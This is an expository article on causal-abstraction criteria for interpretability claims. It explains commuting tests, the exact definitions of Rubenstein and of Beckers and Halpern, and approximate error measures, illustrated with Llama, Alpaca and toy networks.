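# Criteria for claiming that a neural network implements a high-level model

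## What it means to say that a network implements a high-level model

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often claim that a network *implements* a simpler algorithm, one short enough for a person to write down and follow. But the network may have billions of parameters, none labeled with the step it performs, so the claim needs a criterion for deciding whether the network and the algorithm correspond. The criteria discussed here come from the study of causal models. They compare what happens in the network and in the algorithm when someone interferes with each.

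One claim of this kind concerns Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) claims that when a user asks which month comes six months after August, the model computes the answer, February, in two steps. It adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Language models represent months as points around a circle, and small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around as on a clock, compute with circles of that sort. It was therefore reasonable to expect that Llama would instead move six places around a circle of twelve and reach February without ever producing 14.

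Both procedures give the same answer to every such question, so the answers alone cannot show which one the network uses. The researchers therefore intervened on its activations (the numbers that a network's units hold while it processes an input), copying part of them from a run on a month question into a run on an ordinary sum. If the network had computed 14 on its way to February, it should now complete the sum with 14. In over 60% of cases the output was the predicted number or, oddly, that number plus 100, and it was never the name of a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers, which is hard to explain if the network uses a circle of twelve months. This is good evidence for the addition step, but a sizeable minority of cases remain unexplained, and the researchers did not study how the network gets from 14 to February.

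### Causal models and interventions

To state such a claim exactly, one describes both the network and the simpler procedure as structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, some set from outside the model and the rest each computed from other variables by a stated equation, so one can work out what happens when a variable is held at some value. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call a full setting of the outside inputs a context. In a model without loops, the context and the equations determine every other variable. A probabilistic causal model adds a probability distribution over the outside inputs, which gives every other variable a distribution too.

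*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The outside inputs, E1, E2 and E3, are fair coin flips. The equations for the bulbs are B1 = E1 and B2 = E2, and the room is light (L = 1) if B1, B2 or E3 equals 1. Without interventions, the room is light with probability 7/8.

An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values by replacing their equations with constants, and the rest of the model computes as usual. Taking out the first bulb replaces B1 = E1 with B1 = 0, which lowers the chance of light to 3/4. Taking out both bulbs lowers it to 1/2. Rubenstein and colleagues also attach to each model a list of allowed interventions, and this list determines which claims pass. In their room nobody can reach the switch or draw a curtain, so the list contains only the removal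 of bulbs.

A neural network easily fits this description. Each activation is a variable, the weights supply its equation, and the input is the context. Experimenters can also read and overwrite every variable exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Causal Abstraction* that claims about networks can face "the highest standard of rigorous falsification", and need not be "just-so" stories with no connection to the network's workings. The low-level model is the network, treated as a causal model over its activations, and the high-level model is the simpler model that it supposedly implements. For Llama, the high-level model has four variables: the number of the starting month, the offset, their sum, and the month that corresponds to the sum.

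### The commuting test

Two maps connect the network to the high-level model. The state map τ assigns each network state a state of the high-level model. For example, it should map Llama's state partway through the August question to month 8, offset 6, sum 14, and answer February. The intervention map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. For example, it should translate overwriting the activations that carry 14 with the pattern for 15 into setting the sum to 15.

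The test compares two routes from the same starting point. On one route the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the resulting state with τ. On the other, the experimenter translates the intervention with ω, applies it to the high-level model, and runs that. In the Llama example both routes ought to end at March. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states the requirement in just these terms: intervening and then abstracting should agree with abstracting and then intervening. Mathematicians call a diagram whose routes agree a commuting diagram, hence the name of the test. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, with L for the low-level model and H for the high-level one, the condition is

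$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every low-level intervention *i* that ω covers. For probabilistic models the comparison is between distributions. Beckers and Halpern, following Rubenstein and colleagues, write it as

$$\tau(\Pr\nolimits_L^{\,i}) = \Pr\nolimits_H^{\,\omega(i)}$$

where the left side is the distribution of translated network states after intervention *i*, and the right side is the distribution that the high-level model gives after the translated intervention.

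A badly chosen high-level variable can make the condition impossible to meet. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted one another. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradictions to total cholesterol being the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both translate to "raise total cholesterol", so no equation for the effect of the total can match the outcomes of both.

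Other interventions have no sensible translation. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups, where the high-level model keeps only each group's total and the winner. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes does not fix any group's total, so it is unclear what ω should map it to. They exclude this intervention and allow only interventions on the campaign's advertisements. This is reasonable in an election model, but it also shows that whoever makes a claim has some freedom to choose the tests for it.

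### Agreement of outputs, of observations and under intervention

A network and a high-level model can agree to different degrees, and much confusion comes from describing a weak kind of agreement in terms that imply a stronger one.

Output agreement is the weakest sense in which a network can implement a high-level model. It requires only that the network and the model produce the same outputs for the same inputs or, if chance is involved, the same outputs equally often. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studies Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying yes only if a price falls between two bounds. The paper considers four algorithms for the task. One checks the lower bound as a separate step, another checks both bounds, a third measures the distance from the midpoint of the range, and a fourth handles the range as a single unit.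 All four solve the task perfectly, so output agreement can't distinguish between them.

Observational agreement is tested by examining the network's internal states without intervening on them. One runs the network on many inputs, translates each state with τ, and checks whether each combination of values of the high-level variables occurs as often as the high-level model predicts. This is the commuting test restricted to the intervention that does nothing. Much evidence from probes is observational in this sense. A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, and a good score shows that the quantity can be read from them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in the network's behaviour.

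The commuting test requires interventional agreement when the list contains real interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate how this differs from prediction. If a probe can predict from some layer whether a language model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the layer and refusal. To claim that the layer has an effect, one has to change it and see whether refusals change.

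Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's state on one input with the value it takes on another. The two algorithms with separate boundary checks predicted the outcome in about 85% of cases, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The midpoint and single-range algorithms reached at most about 72%. A randomly chosen map scores about 50% for the boundary checks and about 60% for the other two, so the gap between the two pairs is larger when measured against these baselines.

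### An example network with one false claim and one true one

A network with three variables is enough to show that observational and interventional agreement can differ. The input X1 is a fair coin flip. A second unit, X2, is a noisy copy of the input that equals X1 with probability 0.9 and the opposite value otherwise. The output is Y = X1, so X2 has no effect on it.

Suppose someone falsely claims that X2 in this network carries a high-level variable Z, in a model where Z is a fair coin and Y equals Z with probability 0.9. The state map sets Z to the value of X2 and leaves Y unchanged, and the intervention map turns "force X2 to 1" into "force Z to 1". The true claim is that X1 carries Z, in a model where Z is a fair coin and Y always equals Z. Its maps are the same, with X1 in place of X2.

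Both claims fit the observed data exactly. In undisturbed runs, X2 and Y are both 0 in 45% of cases and both 1 in another 45%. In 5% of cases X2 is 0 and Y is 1, and in the other 5% X2 is 1 and Y is 0. The false claim's model gives Z and Y the same frequencies. X1 and Y are both 0 in half of the runs and both 1 in the other half, and the true claim's model gives Z and Y those frequencies. More data from undisturbed runs would never count against either claim.

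Forcing X2 to 1 leaves Y equal to 1 in 50% of runs, because the equation Y = X1 does not include X2. The false claim's model predicts that forcing Z to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 90% of runs. Forcing X1 to 1 makes Y equal 1 in every run, as the true claim's model predicts.

| | Network, reading Z off X2 | Model in the false claim | Network, reading Z off X1 | Model in the true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
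| Chance that Y = 1, undisturbed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Y = Z, undisturbed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after forcing Z's carrier (or Z) to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The false claim comes from confusing observing a value with setting it. Observing that X2 is 1 is good evidence that Y is 1, because both depend on X1, but setting X2 to 1 removes its dependence on X1 and so provides no evidence about Y.

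Forcing Y to 1 instead would not have exposed the error. X2 remains a fair coin in the network and Z remains a fair coin in the high-level model, so the two routes agree. The false claim would therefore pass a test that allowed only interventions on Y.

Something very like X2 occurs in real language models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen-3-1.7B on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state changes over time and emits a visible symbol at each step. A simple bigram prediction uses only the latest symbol to predict the next one. This prediction could be read off the network's activations with high accuracy in both of two settings. In one, the latest symbol was almost enough to identify the hidden state, and overwriting the bigram prediction steered the output nearly as well as overwriting the ideal estimate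 of the hidden state. In the other, where symbols were noisy and the state changed slowly, overwriting the bigram prediction had essentially no effect, so the network's output did not depend on it.

### Two questions for any criterion

The claim about X2 is false, but it has the merit that an experiment can refute it. The experiment is to force X2 to 1 a few hundred times and count how often Y equals 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports growing calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable in this way. So one question to ask about any criterion is what result would refute a claim made under it.

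The answer is less clear for large networks than in the three-variable case. Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers have to decide how much mismatch to accept. The maps τ and ω also come from a search, and Wu and colleagues concede that when the search finds no good match, it may have missed one that exists. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the hypothesis that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, but allows that the models may contain no carry variable. A poor score on that hypothesis could mean that the variable doesn't exist or that the search failed to find it.

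When several models pass, they are sometimes compatible. For example, of the two algorithms that did well on Alpaca, one tracks the lower-bound check and the other tracks both the lower-bound and upper-bound checks. But the models that pass can also conflict, and there may be a great many of them. Philosophers have long worried that a loose enough mapping lets almost any physical system implement almost any computation, and a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes this worry precise for neural networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats passing a causal test as necessary for a valid interpretation and looks for further conditions to add.

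Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the permitted evidence and stated assumptions single it out, rather than narrowing the options only to a class of equivalent explanations. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which class their evidence does not rule out. If that class contains several rival algorithms, researchers still have to decide whether to claim that the network implements each of them or only what they have in common.

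## Exact criteria based on a function from network states to model states

A false claim that a network implements a model can pass the commuting test if whoever makes it picks a convenient distribution of inputs, list of interventions or, in some versions, intervention map ω. Rubenstein and colleagues gave the original definition, exact transformation, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as perhaps the first and weakest in the literature. Beckers and Halpern tightened it in four steps, each of which still requires perfect agreement: uniform transformation, τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction.

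### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues start with two probabilistic causal models, a state map τ, and a list of allowed interventions for each model, $\mathcal{I}_L$ and $\mathcal{I}_H$. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if some intervention map ω from $\mathcal{I}_L$ to $\mathcal{I}_H$ satisfies the commuting condition for distributions, $\tau(\Pr_L^{i}) = \Pr_H^{\omega(i)}$, for every *i* in $\mathcal{I}_L$. The map ω must be surjective, so that every intervention in $\mathcal{I}_H$ corresponds to at least one in $\mathcal{I}_L$. Otherwise the high-level model could make predictions about interventions that nobody can carry out. The map ω must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention extends another by forcing further variables, its translation must extend or equal the other's.

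Rubenstein and colleagues show that without the order requirement, a wrong high-level model can meet the criterion. In their example, the high-level model keeps only the sum of X1 and X2 and a third variable that depends on the sum. Without intervention, X2 equals −X1, so the sum is always 0, but in the high-level model it is wrongly random, with the same distribution as X1. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum equal to X1, which is random. Every distribution therefore matches if ω maps "do nothing" to "set the sum to 0" and "set X2 to 0" to "do nothing", but the order requirement rules out this ω.

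A more useful case is averaging. Suppose that *n* causes, W1 to W*n*, affect *m* results, Z1 to Z*m*, through a linear equation with some noise, and that each cause contributes the same total amount *a* to the results. A high-level model that keeps only the two averages is then an exact transformation, with the equation

$$\bar{Z} = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar{W} + \text{noise}$$

(The correct coefficient is *an*/*m*, as Beckers and Halpern have it, but Rubenstein and colleagues print *a*/*m*.) Total cholesterol fails this condition because LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease. The result also depends on the list of interventions. Those listed here force all the causes at once, all the results at once, or both. If the list included forcing W1 alone, no high-level intervention would correspond to it, because the average would remain random.

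Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that, in a model without loops, leaving out any variable that no allowed intervention changes is an exact transformation. This is useful for claims about networks because these claims ignore nearly all of the activations.

### Agreement for every distribution of inputs

Beckers and Halpern's first reason for tightening the definition is that a well-chosen distribution can hide differences between models. They take two unrelated deterministic models, allow only the intervention that does nothing, and give probability 1 to a single context in each. Each model then has one possible outcome. If τ sends every state of one model to the outcome of the other, the distributions match, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. By this standard, Llama would implement the election model with 99 voters if we ran it only on the August question, never intervened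 on it, and fixed the voters' context too.

A uniform transformation must work for every distribution. For deterministic models with fixed τ and ω, Beckers and Halpern require that for every distribution over low-level contexts there is some distribution over high-level contexts that makes the transformation exact. They prove (for lists that one can enumerate) that this is equivalent to the existence of a function $\tau_U$ from low-level contexts to high-level contexts with

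$$\tau(L(u, i)) = H(\tau_U(u), \omega(i))$$

for every context *u* and every allowed intervention *i*. Here $L(u, i)$ is the state that the low-level model reaches in context *u* under intervention *i*, and $H$ works the same way for the high-level model. Probabilities have dropped out. The two models have to agree input by input, and rare inputs count as much as common ones.

### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

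Their second reason is that a freely chosen ω can also hide differences between models. Take two models with the binary variables X1 and X2. In the first, X1 causes X2, which always copies it. In the second, X1 and X2 have separate outside inputs and don't affect each other. Let τ be the identity, so that each state translates to itself. The first model's list contains only interventions that force X1, and the second's contains only those that force both variables to the same value. If ω translates "set X1 to 1" as "set X1 and X2 to 1", both models end with X1 = X2 = 1, and likewise for 0. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although X1 affects X2 only in the first.

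The trouble is that ω adds something to the intervention that τ does not. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) likewise points out that an exact transformation needs an intervention map separate from the state map. Beckers and Halpern remove the freedom by computing ω from τ. Write $\mathrm{Rst}_L(x)$ for the set of all low-level states in which the variables X have the values *x*, and $\mathrm{Rst}_H(y)$ for the corresponding set of high-level states. Then

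$$\omega_\tau(X \leftarrow x) = (Y \leftarrow y) \quad \text{if} \quad \tau(\mathrm{Rst}_L(x)) = \mathrm{Rst}_H(y)$$

where the arrow stands for forcing variables to values. In words, one takes every low-level state compatible with the intervention and translates all of them. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, that is the translation. For Llama, the states in which the relevant activations carry 15 should translate to all high-level states whose sum is 15, with every combination of month, offset and answer among them. The intervention is therefore "set the sum to 15". In the two-variable example τ is the identity, so $\omega_\tau$ is as well. "Set X1 to 1" now has to mean the same thing in both models, and the false equivalence disappears.

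Sometimes no high-level intervention fits, and $\omega_\tau$ is undefined. For example, forcing voter 3 to vote yes leaves the total for voter 3's group anywhere from 1 to 33. A high-level intervention can fix the total at one number or leave it free to range from 0 to 33, but it cannot exclude only 0. Excluding the intervention on voter 3 therefore follows from τ, though it earlier looked like a modeler's convenience. Forcing all 33 voters in the group does have a translation, because it fixes the total.

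Beckers and Halpern also require τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state corresponds to some low-level state. Without this condition, a high-level model could include an invented switch that is on in every state that τ produces, and arbitrary equations for what would happen if it were off. Zennaro's (2022) review of the competing definitions, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, notes that Rubenstein and colleagues allow high-level variables with no low-level explanation.

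With these pieces, the high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one if τ is surjective, a surjective $\tau_U$ satisfies the input-by-input equation with $\omega_\tau$ in place of ω, and the high-level list is exactly the translation of the low-level list:

$$\mathcal{I}_H = \omega_\tau(\mathcal{I}_L)$$

### Strong abstraction and the example network

τ-abstraction still lets the claimant choose the low-level list. In the network with X1, X2 and Y, suppose that the list contains only interventions on Y and the one that does nothing. The false claim, that X2 carries Z, is then a τ-abstraction. The function $\tau_U$ only has to reinterpret the noise: whenever noise makes X2 differ from X1 in the network, the high-level model says that noise made Y differ from Z. Every undisturbed run matches, and so does every run in which someone forces Y.

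Strong abstraction takes this choice away. Let $\mathcal{I}_L^\tau$ be the set of all low-level interventions for which $\omega_\tau$ is defined, and $\mathcal{I}_H^*$ the set of all possible high-level interventions. A strong abstraction is a τ-abstraction in which

$$\mathcal{I}_L = \mathcal{I}_L^\tau \quad \text{and} \quad \omega_\tau(\mathcal{I}_L^\tau) = \mathcal{I}_H^*$$

So every high-level intervention needs a counterpart in the network, and the models must agree under every network intervention that has a translation.

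Forcing X2 to 1 translates to forcing Z to 1, so it is now on the list of interventions. Y then equals 1 with probability 0.5 in the network but 0.9 in the false claim's model, which refutes the claim. Even under exact transformation, if the list included forcing X2, the claim would still fail with a different ω, because no intervention in the high-level model matches the translated result. That result has Z fixed at 1 and Y split evenly, whereas any high-level intervention that fixes Z at 1 either leaves Y equal to 1 in 90% of runs or fixes Y as well.

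Forcing X1 to 1 also refutes the false claim. The claim assigns X1 to no high-level variable, so this intervention corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model. The probability that Y equals 1 should therefore stay at 0.5, but it rises to 1.

The true claim, that X1 carries Z, still passes. When Y is forced, Z is still equally likely to take either of its two values in both models. Forcing X2 corresponds to no intervention on the high-level model, and it changes neither X1 nor Y.

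Beckers and Halpern don't think every good abstraction has to be strong. In one of their examples, the low-level model describes an object by its speed, height and mass, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Forcing the mass to 2 kg rules out no combination of energies, since speed and height can still produce any of them, so it translates to doing nothing at the high level. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles its kinetic energy, so the abstraction is not strong. It is still a sensible τ-abstraction if the list of interventions contains only those that set all three quantities together.

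Another example is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels whose high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and setting one can restrict the values the other can take. Similarly, if a claim reads two high-level variables off overlapping sets of neurons, the overlap may restrict which pairs of values can occur.

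### Constructive abstraction

The strictest definition adds a condition on location. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus possibly a group of leftovers. Each high-level variable depends only on its own group:

$$\tau(v) = (\tau_1(z_1), \ldots, \tau_n(z_n))$$

where $z_k$ is the part of the low-level state *v* that belongs to group *k*. In the election, the 33 votes in each group determine that group's total. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* works through this case and confirms that it is constructive once the list includes interventions on whole groups of voters.

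*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that an exact transformation establishes that the network and the high-level model agree under corresponding interventions, but doesn't show where the network represents each of the model's variables. When people say that a network "has" a variable, they usually mean something like a separate group of coordinates that represents it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses separate groups to ensure that the network keeps the algorithm's variables disentangled. The groups need not consist of individual neurons, because researchers often rotate a layer's coordinates first.

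Using groups also leaves the claimant with less to choose. Geiger and colleagues show that choosing the groups and a rule for reading each one determines both τ and ω, and that any such choice amounts to three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values that the high-level model does not distinguish.

Taken literally, however, the definition is too strict for deep networks. Suppose a claim about Llama places the sum in a middle layer and assigns the earlier layers to the leftovers. Overwriting an early layer then translates to doing nothing in the high-level model, just as forcing the mass did, although it may well change the sum. The claim would fail even if the rest of the computation worked exactly as described. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* avoids this problem by testing only interventions that force whole groups and letting the leftovers compute as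 usual. This version seems better for neural networks.

It is unclear how much the condition on location adds. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. John Wentworth doubts this in the blog post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. Wentworth withdrew a first counterexample about fluids and particles, then proposed another in which the low-level model scrambles its variables.

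A small version of the scrambling idea has two inputs, two storage slots and a switch. When the switch is off, the first slot copies the first input and the second slot copies the second. When it is on, each slot copies the other input instead. The high-level model has the two inputs and a copy of each, with no switch. τ computes the copy of the first input from the switch and the slot it selects. To force that copy to 1, one sets the switch and then the slot it selects. This satisfies the conditions for strong abstraction, but both copies depend on the switch, so τ cannot compute them from separate groups of variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also gives strong abstractions that are not constructive. Since Beckers and Halpern never specified the technical conditions, their conjecture may hold in some restricted form. But a network that stored a quantity in different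 places on different inputs would resemble the switch example, and a search for one fixed group of neurons would miss that quantity.

### What refutes an exact claim

| Definition | What it requires | What refutes a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Equal distributions under every allowed intervention, for one distribution of inputs and some ω | Results under the allowed interventions that no permitted ω can match |
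| Uniform transformation | The same for every distribution of inputs | One input that no high-level context matches under all allowed interventions |
| τ-abstraction | The same, with ω derived from a surjective τ | One such input under the derived ω, or a high-level state that no network state translates to |
| Strong abstraction | The same for every intervention that has a translation | One such input under any of these interventions, or a high-level intervention with no counterpart in the network |
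| Constructive abstraction | The same, with a separate group of activations for each high-level variable | Any of the above, or a high-level variable that τ cannot read from its own group alone |

Each definition requires agreement in every case it covers, so in principle one failure is enough to refute a claim. The false claim about X2 can be refuted with one input. If X1, X2 and Y are all 0 in a run, the only high-level context that fits has Z = 0 and no noise. If X2 is then forced to 1 on the same input, the model predicts that Y becomes 1, but Y stays 0 in the network. An exact transformation compares distributions, so refuting it usually takes enough runs to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

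Passing tests does not prove that a network implements a high-level model unless the tests cover every case. *PLOT* (2026), which looks for where a network represents high-level variables, notes that a high score for interchange interventions on the tested pairs of inputs does not by itself establish an exact or a constructive abstraction. A failed test rules out the high-level model only in combination with a particular τ, so the network may still implement that model under a different τ.

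An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how easily an exact claim can go wrong. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Its three hidden units hold max(*a* − *b*, 0), max(*b* − *a*, 0) and *a* + *b*, and its output is half their sum. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether *a* is at least as large as *b*, and outputs *a* or *b* accordingly. Geiger and colleagues present this model as a constructive abstraction of the network, in which the first two hidden units together correspond to the intermediate variable.

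The high-level model matches the network's output on every input but fails under intervention. On the inputs 1 and 2, the hidden units hold 0, 1 and 3, and the output is 2. On the inputs 6 and 1, the first two units hold 5 and 0. If we copy these two values into the run on 1 and 2, the network's output becomes (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4. The corresponding intervention on the high-level model makes it treat the first number as the larger and output 1. The outputs differ because the first two units encode the size of the difference as well as its direction, and the network uses the size. A model whose intermediate variable is the absolute difference, and whose output is half the sum of that variable, *a* and *b*, predicts 4. It also matches the network's output for any other values forced on the two units.

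Someone designed that network by hand to compute a maximum exactly. For trained networks, the intervention that does nothing is often enough to refute an exact claim. Alpaca gets roughly 15% of the price questions wrong, so no algorithm that always answers correctly can be an exact abstraction of it over all of those questions. The addition step in Llama predicts the outcome of most interventions but far from all, so it fails as well. An exact criterion therefore rejects these claims along with the false claim about X2, though they are clearly much closer to the truth. Geiger and colleagues call the exact notions "all-or-nothing" and want a graded one for practical use. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) provides one by measuring the distance between the results of the two routes of the commuting test.

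## Approximate criteria that average error over inputs and interventions

Beckers and Halpern developed their graded criterion with Frederick Eberhardt in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. They hold that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful. In their main example, a model of the El Niño climate pattern reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to one variable each, and its predictions only approximate the actual outcomes.

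### The error of a single run

Their measure starts with a metric on the high-level states, written $d_H$, which gives the distance between any two states. If an experimenter carries out intervention *i* on the network in context *u*, the error of that run is

$$e(u,i) = d_H\big(\tau(L(u,i)),\ H(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i))\big)$$

The first state is the translation of what happened in the network, and the second is the high-level model's prediction. As in τ-abstraction, $\omega_\tau$ translates the intervention and $\tau_U$ translates the context.

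Researchers choose the metric to suit their interests. For example, if the variables are gender and height among others, someone who doesn't care about gender can give it a weight of zero. Strictly, this breaks the rule that only identical states have distance zero, so an error of zero no longer implies an exact abstraction. The choice of metric matters for Llama, which sometimes output 114 when the high-level model predicted 14. The error is 100 if the metric is the numerical difference, 1 if it only checks whether the numbers are equal, and 0 if it compares only their last two digits. Feucht and colleagues counted such outputs as successes in their figure of over 60%, which amounts to comparing only the last two digits.

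### The worst case, the average and the threshold

The strictest way to combine the errors of many runs is to take the largest:

$$\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i,\,u}\ e(u,i)$$

The maximum covers every allowed intervention and every context. The minimum selects the context map most favorable to the claim. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if the result is at most α. When α = 0, this is the same as τ-abstraction.

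The worst-case error over inputs and interventions reflects any failure, but it can't distinguish a few failures from many. If the metric gives 1 when two states differ and 0 when they are the same, the false claim that X2 carries Z gets the worst possible score, 1. So does every algorithm that Wu and colleagues tested on Alpaca, because Alpaca gets some of the price questions wrong.

For probabilistic models, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern replace the maximum over contexts with an average:

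$$\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i}\ \sum_u \Pr\nolimits_L(u)\, e(u,i)$$

Here $\tau_U$ must also map the network's distribution of contexts to the high-level model's. The criterion still takes the maximum over interventions, so the error averaged over contexts must be small for every intervention.

The false claim scores 0.5 on this measure if the experimenter can force X2 to 0, force it to 1 or leave the network alone. In each context, the network's Y is the same whether X2 is forced to 0 or 1. The high-level model's Y changes, because it equals Z or, when noise flips it, the opposite of Z. Exactly one of the model's two predictions is therefore wrong in each context, whatever $\tau_U$ is. The average errors for the two forced values add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5. Both are exactly 0.5 under a context map that makes the model agree with the network when the experimenter leaves it alone.

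A third measure is for researchers who care only about serious errors. It replaces the average with the probability that the error reaches some threshold β:

$$\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i}\ \Pr\nolimits_L\big(\{u : e(u,i) \ge \beta\}\big)$$

These measures can rank two networks differently. Suppose a high-level model adds two numbers, and we compare two networks with it on the same inputs. Network A's answer is always 1 too high, while Network B's is 100 too high on 1% of inputs and correct on the rest.

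| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst error | 1 | 100 |
| Average error | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of an error of at least 10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Chance of an error of at least 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

An average hides even serious errors on rare inputs. A network might follow an algorithm except when the input contains a trigger phrase, which occurs in one input in a million. With a metric that counts every mismatch as 1, its average error is at most one in a million, even if the algorithm is useless for predicting what the network does after the trigger. If half of the test inputs contained the trigger, the average error could be as high as 0.5. The threshold hides small errors, however common they are. With β = 10, network A looks perfect although it never gives the right answer.

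### How the experimenter carries out an intervention

A criterion that averages error over contexts still takes the maximum error over interventions on the low-level model, including many that nobody would ever carry out. For example, one could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a model of room temperature should be judged mostly on what happens when a heater with a fan spreads the heat much more evenly. Similarly, many patterns of activation in a network may translate to "set the sum to 15", including patterns that no input ever produces.

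*Approximate Causal Abstraction* deals with this by adding an intervention distribution. For each high-level intervention *j*, it gives the probability $\Pr_I(i \mid j)$ that the experimenter carries out *j* by means of the low-level intervention *i*. The measure becomes

$$\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{j}\ \sum_u \Pr\nolimits_L(u) \sum_i \Pr\nolimits_I(i \mid j)\, e(u,i)$$

The maximum now covers only high-level interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues would instead delete the strange interventions from the list. Rischel and Weichwald, in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prefer probabilities because a list can't show which of the remaining interventions are more likely. They point out that even a model that uses total cholesterol can have a low error if the only interventions are diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL.

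But a claimant can also choose the intervention distribution to suit the claim. The distribution must give every low-level version of an intervention some probability, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. In the example network, the experimenter can set Z to 1 by forcing only X2 to 1 or by forcing both X1 and X2 to 1. Both have the same translation because the false claim assigns X1 to no high-level variable. Suppose the experimenter nearly always forces X1 to the same value as X2. Y then nearly always equals the value chosen for Z, and the false claim's model predicts that it will do so 90% of the time. The average error drops from 0.5 to about 0.1 because the experimenter has overwritten the real cause along with the supposed one. The same could happen in a language model if someone tested a claim about one feature by overwriting the whole layer that contains it.

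### Equal distributions and matched states

The average error compares the two models run by run. A weaker comparison uses only how often each outcome occurs. By that measure, the network and the model in the false claim differ by 0.4 in the probability that Y equals 1, whichever value the experimenter forces X2 to take. This is less than the average error of 0.5.

The difference between the two comparisons can be much larger. Let X and N be independent fair coins, with N an outside input that nobody intervenes on. In the low-level model, Y = N. In the high-level model, Y = N xor X, so Y equals N if X is 0 and the opposite of N if X is 1. The state map is the identity. Without intervention, all four combinations of X and Y are equally likely in both models. In both, forcing either X or Y leaves the other a fair coin. The two models therefore have the same distribution under every intervention,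 although X has no effect on Y in the low-level model and always affects it in the high-level one.

The best average error for this pair is 0.5, as bad as the false claim's. In any context, changing X from 0 to 1 doesn't change the low-level Y but flips the high-level Y, so the high-level prediction must be wrong for one of the two values of X.

The fair-coin pair contradicts Proposition 4.5 of the preprint *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. For probabilistic models, the preprint defines τ-abstraction as equality of distributions under every allowed intervention. Under the proposition, a model is a τ-abstraction if and only if its average error can be zero. The pair meets the definition, but its average error is 0.5. The conference version, *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), contains the same definitions and proposition. Zero error does imply equal distributions,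 but the converse fails. It would hold if the definition required a single context map that makes the states agree under every intervention, as it does for deterministic models.

The discrepancy comes from the order of the minimum and the maximum, which requires a single $\tau_U$ to serve for all interventions. If we could match runs differently for each intervention, the lowest average error would be 0 for the fair coins and 0.4 for the false claim. This error would be a Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Rischel and Weichwald describe the measure of Beckers and colleagues as a Wasserstein distance, but this description fits a comparison of distributions better than it fits the formula with a single $\tau_U$.

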